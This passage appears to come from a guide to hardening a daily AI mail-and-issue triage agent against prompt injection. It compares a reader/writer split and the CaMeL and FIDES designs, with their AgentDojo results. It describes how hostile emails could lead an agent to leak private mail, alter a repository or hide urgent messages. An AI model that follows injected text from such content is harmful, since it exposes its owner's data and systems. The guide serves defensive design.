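The formula is still useful for comparing designs. If a better model cuts p by a factor of ten, the chance of at least one success in 250 attempts falls from 71% to 12%, which is a large improvement but still too high for anything irreversible. The owner has little control over n, because strangers decide how often they write, but can control what a successful attempt can achieve.

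### Separating the reader from the writer

As first built, the job combines strangers' text, private mail and the ability to act in one model context. A redesign can split these between a reader that cannot act and a writer that never receives the strangers' text.

1. At 07:00, a script collects new mail and issues with credentials that can only read. It drops attachments and gives every item an ID.
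2. For each item, the script starts a separate reader session. The reader gets that one email or issue and the sorting rules. It has no tools for files, commands, messages or the web, and it loads no memory.
3. The reader returns a record with three fields: a category from a list of four, an urgency from 0 to 2, and a deadline, which is either a date or "none". There is no field for free text.
4. A second script checks each record against this format and attaches the item's ID itself, so that the reader can't name a different item. It counts the records it rejects.
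5. The writer, which is also ordinary code, updates the task that matches the issue's ID and refuses more than ten changes. It posts issue numbers and links to the shared channel. The mail list, with senders and subject lines as plain text, goes only to the owner's private chat.

"No network access" here means the reader has no tool that can reach the network. The agent software still sends each item to the model provider.

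Giving each email its own session matters more than any wording in the reader's prompt. The session that reads a hostile email contains no other email, so the attacker can steal only the text they wrote. A misled reader can choose among 12 combinations of category and urgency, plus a date, all of which describe the hostile message. Under the Rule of Two, the reader has no C. The writer has B and C but receives only fixed values from outside.

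The redesign has drawbacks. A morning with forty emails and thirty issues now takes 70 short model calls. The reader can't detect when two messages concern the same bug, or when a later email withdraws an earlier request. It misses a deadline that appears only in an attached PDF. Colleagues now get issue numbers instead of a readable summary, and have to click for the details.

Most owners will soon want to add a summary field. This is tolerable if the summary goes only to a person, in a chat that no agent reads. If it goes to a second agent, most of the separation is lost, because a stranger can influence the summary. Anthropic notes that a sub-agent can isolate untrusted content by returning structured facts instead of raw text, but that this creates a new attack route if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's output more than raw tool results.

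### Three published designs

OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* describes a set-up that owners can copy, in which a separate `mail_reader` agent starts once for each incoming email. Each run has its own sandbox, with no access to the agent's workspace. The agent may use one harmless tool, which reports the session's status, and a list explicitly denies it files, commands, the web, the browser and the scheduler. By default, the configuration doesn't announce the result anywhere.

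This works only if two settings are right. Without the custom configuration, the built-in Gmail preset hands each message to the owner's default agent, with all of that agent's tools. Communication between agents is also on by default, so the owner should switch it off or limit which agents the reader may contact. OpenClaw suggests testing the finished set-up by sending an email from another account with a harmless instruction, such as to follow a link and run a command, then checking the transcript. If the reader attempted either, the set-up has failed the test.

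OpenClaw gives no measured results for this reader. The reader outputs a free-text summary, so the risk returns when someone passes that summary to a more capable agent. The triage job would also need something to collect the day's summaries for 07:00.

CaMeL, a 2025 research design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates planning from reading. A privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short Python program that fixes which tools to call and in what order. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted text when the program needs them. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that a special interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. If a hostile email supplies a new recipient address, the interpreter can refuse to send a file there.

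According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, CaMeL stops nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports much better security than with spotlighting or repeating the user's request. It calls the loss of usefulness "comparatively modest" and says this loss should shrink as models get better at writing code.

This design suits a scheduled job unusually well because the privileged model plans from the user's request, and the triage job's request is the same every day. The owner could generate the program once, read it and reuse it, so that no model would plan anything during the 07:00 run. The result would be roughly the five-step redesign.

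Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, take a different approach with a system called FIDES. It attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for who may read it and one for whether its source is trustworthy. When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label. For readers, this means the intersection of the permitted groups:

readers(digest) = readers(email) ∩ readers(issue) = {owner} ∩ everyone = {owner}.

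Before each consequential call, fixed code checks the labels against a policy. A digest that only the owner may read can't go to a channel with four colleagues in it, so FIDES would block both the accidental leak and the hostile one without detecting an attack.

With labels alone, the agent would soon be unable to act, because a single email from a stranger makes everything after it untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text in a variable that the planning model can pass on but can't read. If the plan depends on something in the text, a quarantined model reads it and returns a result in a fixed format. The policy can allow a narrow result, such as a category from a list, where it would block free text. Willison proposed the two-model pattern before FIDES.

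With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. With the policy checks off, practical attacks worked on every planner Costa and colleagues compared, including FIDES, so the protection comes from the checks. With the checks on, FIDES completed on average 8% more tasks than a basic planner when the model was GPT-4o, and 16% more when it was OpenAI's o1. Hiding and revealing data reduced usefulness by 6.3% when the checks were off.

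| Design | What keeps reading apart from acting | Security result | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's restricted reader | A separate agent with no useful tools | No figures, only a test for the owner to run | No figures; the reader can only summarise |
| CaMeL | A program written before any untrusted text arrives | Nearly all AgentDojo attacks stopped | Modest, by two short accounts |
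| FIDES | Labels that fixed code checks before each action | All AgentDojo attacks stopped, with suitable policies | 6.3% with checks off; 8–16% more tasks than a basic planner with checks on |

AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and adaptive attackers have beaten many defences that did well on it. This is less of a concern for a check on labels, which doesn't depend on how the attacker words the message. The policy is the weak point, because the "suitable" policies were for a benchmark whose tasks the researchers knew. The labels won't protect an owner whose policy lets every digest go to the channel.

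Costa and colleagues also assume that the agent's configuration and tool descriptions are trustworthy. If the owner treats a skill as part of that configuration, as most agent software does, FIDES does not protect against a hostile skill. Costa and colleagues add that models make mistakes even when all the data is trustworthy.

Willison objected that application developers can build in an earlier group of designs, which included CaMeL, but that these designs don't help users who connect ready-made tools. The triage job's owner is one of those users, and the five-step version is feasible only because the job is small and always the same.

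### Scoring the job again

The redesign changes how much harm can follow when the model is fooled, but it doesn't make the model harder to fool. If p was 0.5% before, it still is, and the table of yearly odds still applies to the event "the reader follows a stranger's text at least once".

| Path | Likelihood now | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked mail, by mistake | Low | The owner picks the wrong private chat, or shows it to someone |
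| Leaked mail, by attack | Very low | A flaw in the scripts or at a service that handles the mail |
| Altered repository | Low | A stranger's issue gets the wrong urgency or category |
| Poisoned memory | Very low | Nothing in this job writes to memory; another job might change the sorting rules |
| False all-clear | Medium | The reader misjudges an honest message |

The limit of ten changes creates a small new weakness. A stranger who opens thirty issues in one evening can use up the limit and make a real bug wait until the next day. The writer should therefore report when it reaches the limit and how many items are waiting.

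The risk of a false all-clear has fallen least. A hostile email can no longer hide another message, because the two never share a session. But the reader can still misclassify an urgent message without any attack. To take invented numbers, if two urgent messages arrive each week and the reader misclassifies 1% of them, the owner will miss about one a year. Ordinary error may therefore now matter more than attacks.

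Code can reduce this risk too. The private summary can begin with a count, such as "41 received, 41 sorted, 6 shown", so the owner can see if a batch stopped halfway. It can always show messages from a short list of people, whatever the reader decides. The owner can also skim the subject lines of hidden messages once a week. These measures will still miss an urgent message from an unknown sender with a dull subject line, so the owner has to accept that risk or read the inbox.

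### Whether a plain script would do

After the redesign, a model only sorts items into categories. Even that may be unnecessary for the tracker, whose issues already have numbers, dates and labels. A script can list the new issues and add them to the task file.

Both platforms can run such a job without a model. According to Nous Research, the scheduler in Hermes's no-agent mode runs a script and delivers its output verbatim. OpenClaw's command payloads work similarly. A success status is also more informative for a script than for an agent, because OpenClaw records an error when the command returns a non-zero exit code, and a script can be written to return one whenever a check fails.

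A script runs as a command payload, which the agent's approval rules don't cover, so write access to the script is worth restricting. The script should also print only issue numbers and links, so that issue titles written by strangers don't reach the channel.

Mail is harder to sort by rule. A script can put messages from customers first and look for words like "deadline", but it will miss "we need this settled before the board meets". But it gives the same answer every time, and the owner can test it on last month's mail and count what it misses. If the rules find nearly everything that mattered, the job doesn't need a model. If they miss a lot, the owner can keep the reader for mail and give the tracker to the script, so that nobody can reach a model through the public tracker.

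### When to assess the job again

An assessment describes the job as it was on the day the owner assessed it. Any of the five answers can later change without anyone editing the job, or after an edit that looks minor.

| Event | Why the old assessment no longer holds |
|---|---|
| The owner changes the main chat model | An unpinned Hermes job uses the new model at its next run |
| Someone updates the skill, adds another or sets a working directory | The run has new instructions |
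| The owner connects a new tool or broadens a token | The job may read and change more |
| The owner turns on `allow_agent_scheduling` in Hermes | A misled run can create or edit jobs |
| The channel gains a member, or an agent that reads it | The output reaches someone new |
| A colleague's program starts to use the task file | The job can now change whatever that program controls |
| Someone removes a review step | A proposal becomes a direct change |
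| A webhook replaces the clock | Outsiders may choose when the job runs |
| The job's owner changes teams | Nobody may be reading the digest |

Levi rates a job that proposes software updates for human review as a moderate risk. He rates the same job two classes higher if one setting is changed so that it merges the updates automatically.

The owner can prevent some of these changes. Nous Research provides a `--pin` option that ties a job to the current model, and a Hermes agent can't switch a job to a different model. A daily script can detect other changes by comparing the job's full definition, its tool settings and the hash of its skill folder with the copies from the last assessment. If anything differs, the script can send the owner a private message.

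The review date in the inventory is for changes that no script will detect, such as a colleague starting to use the task file for something new. A quarterly check would suit a job that handles private mail. The owner should also reassess the job immediately after any run they can't explain, even if it did no visible harm.
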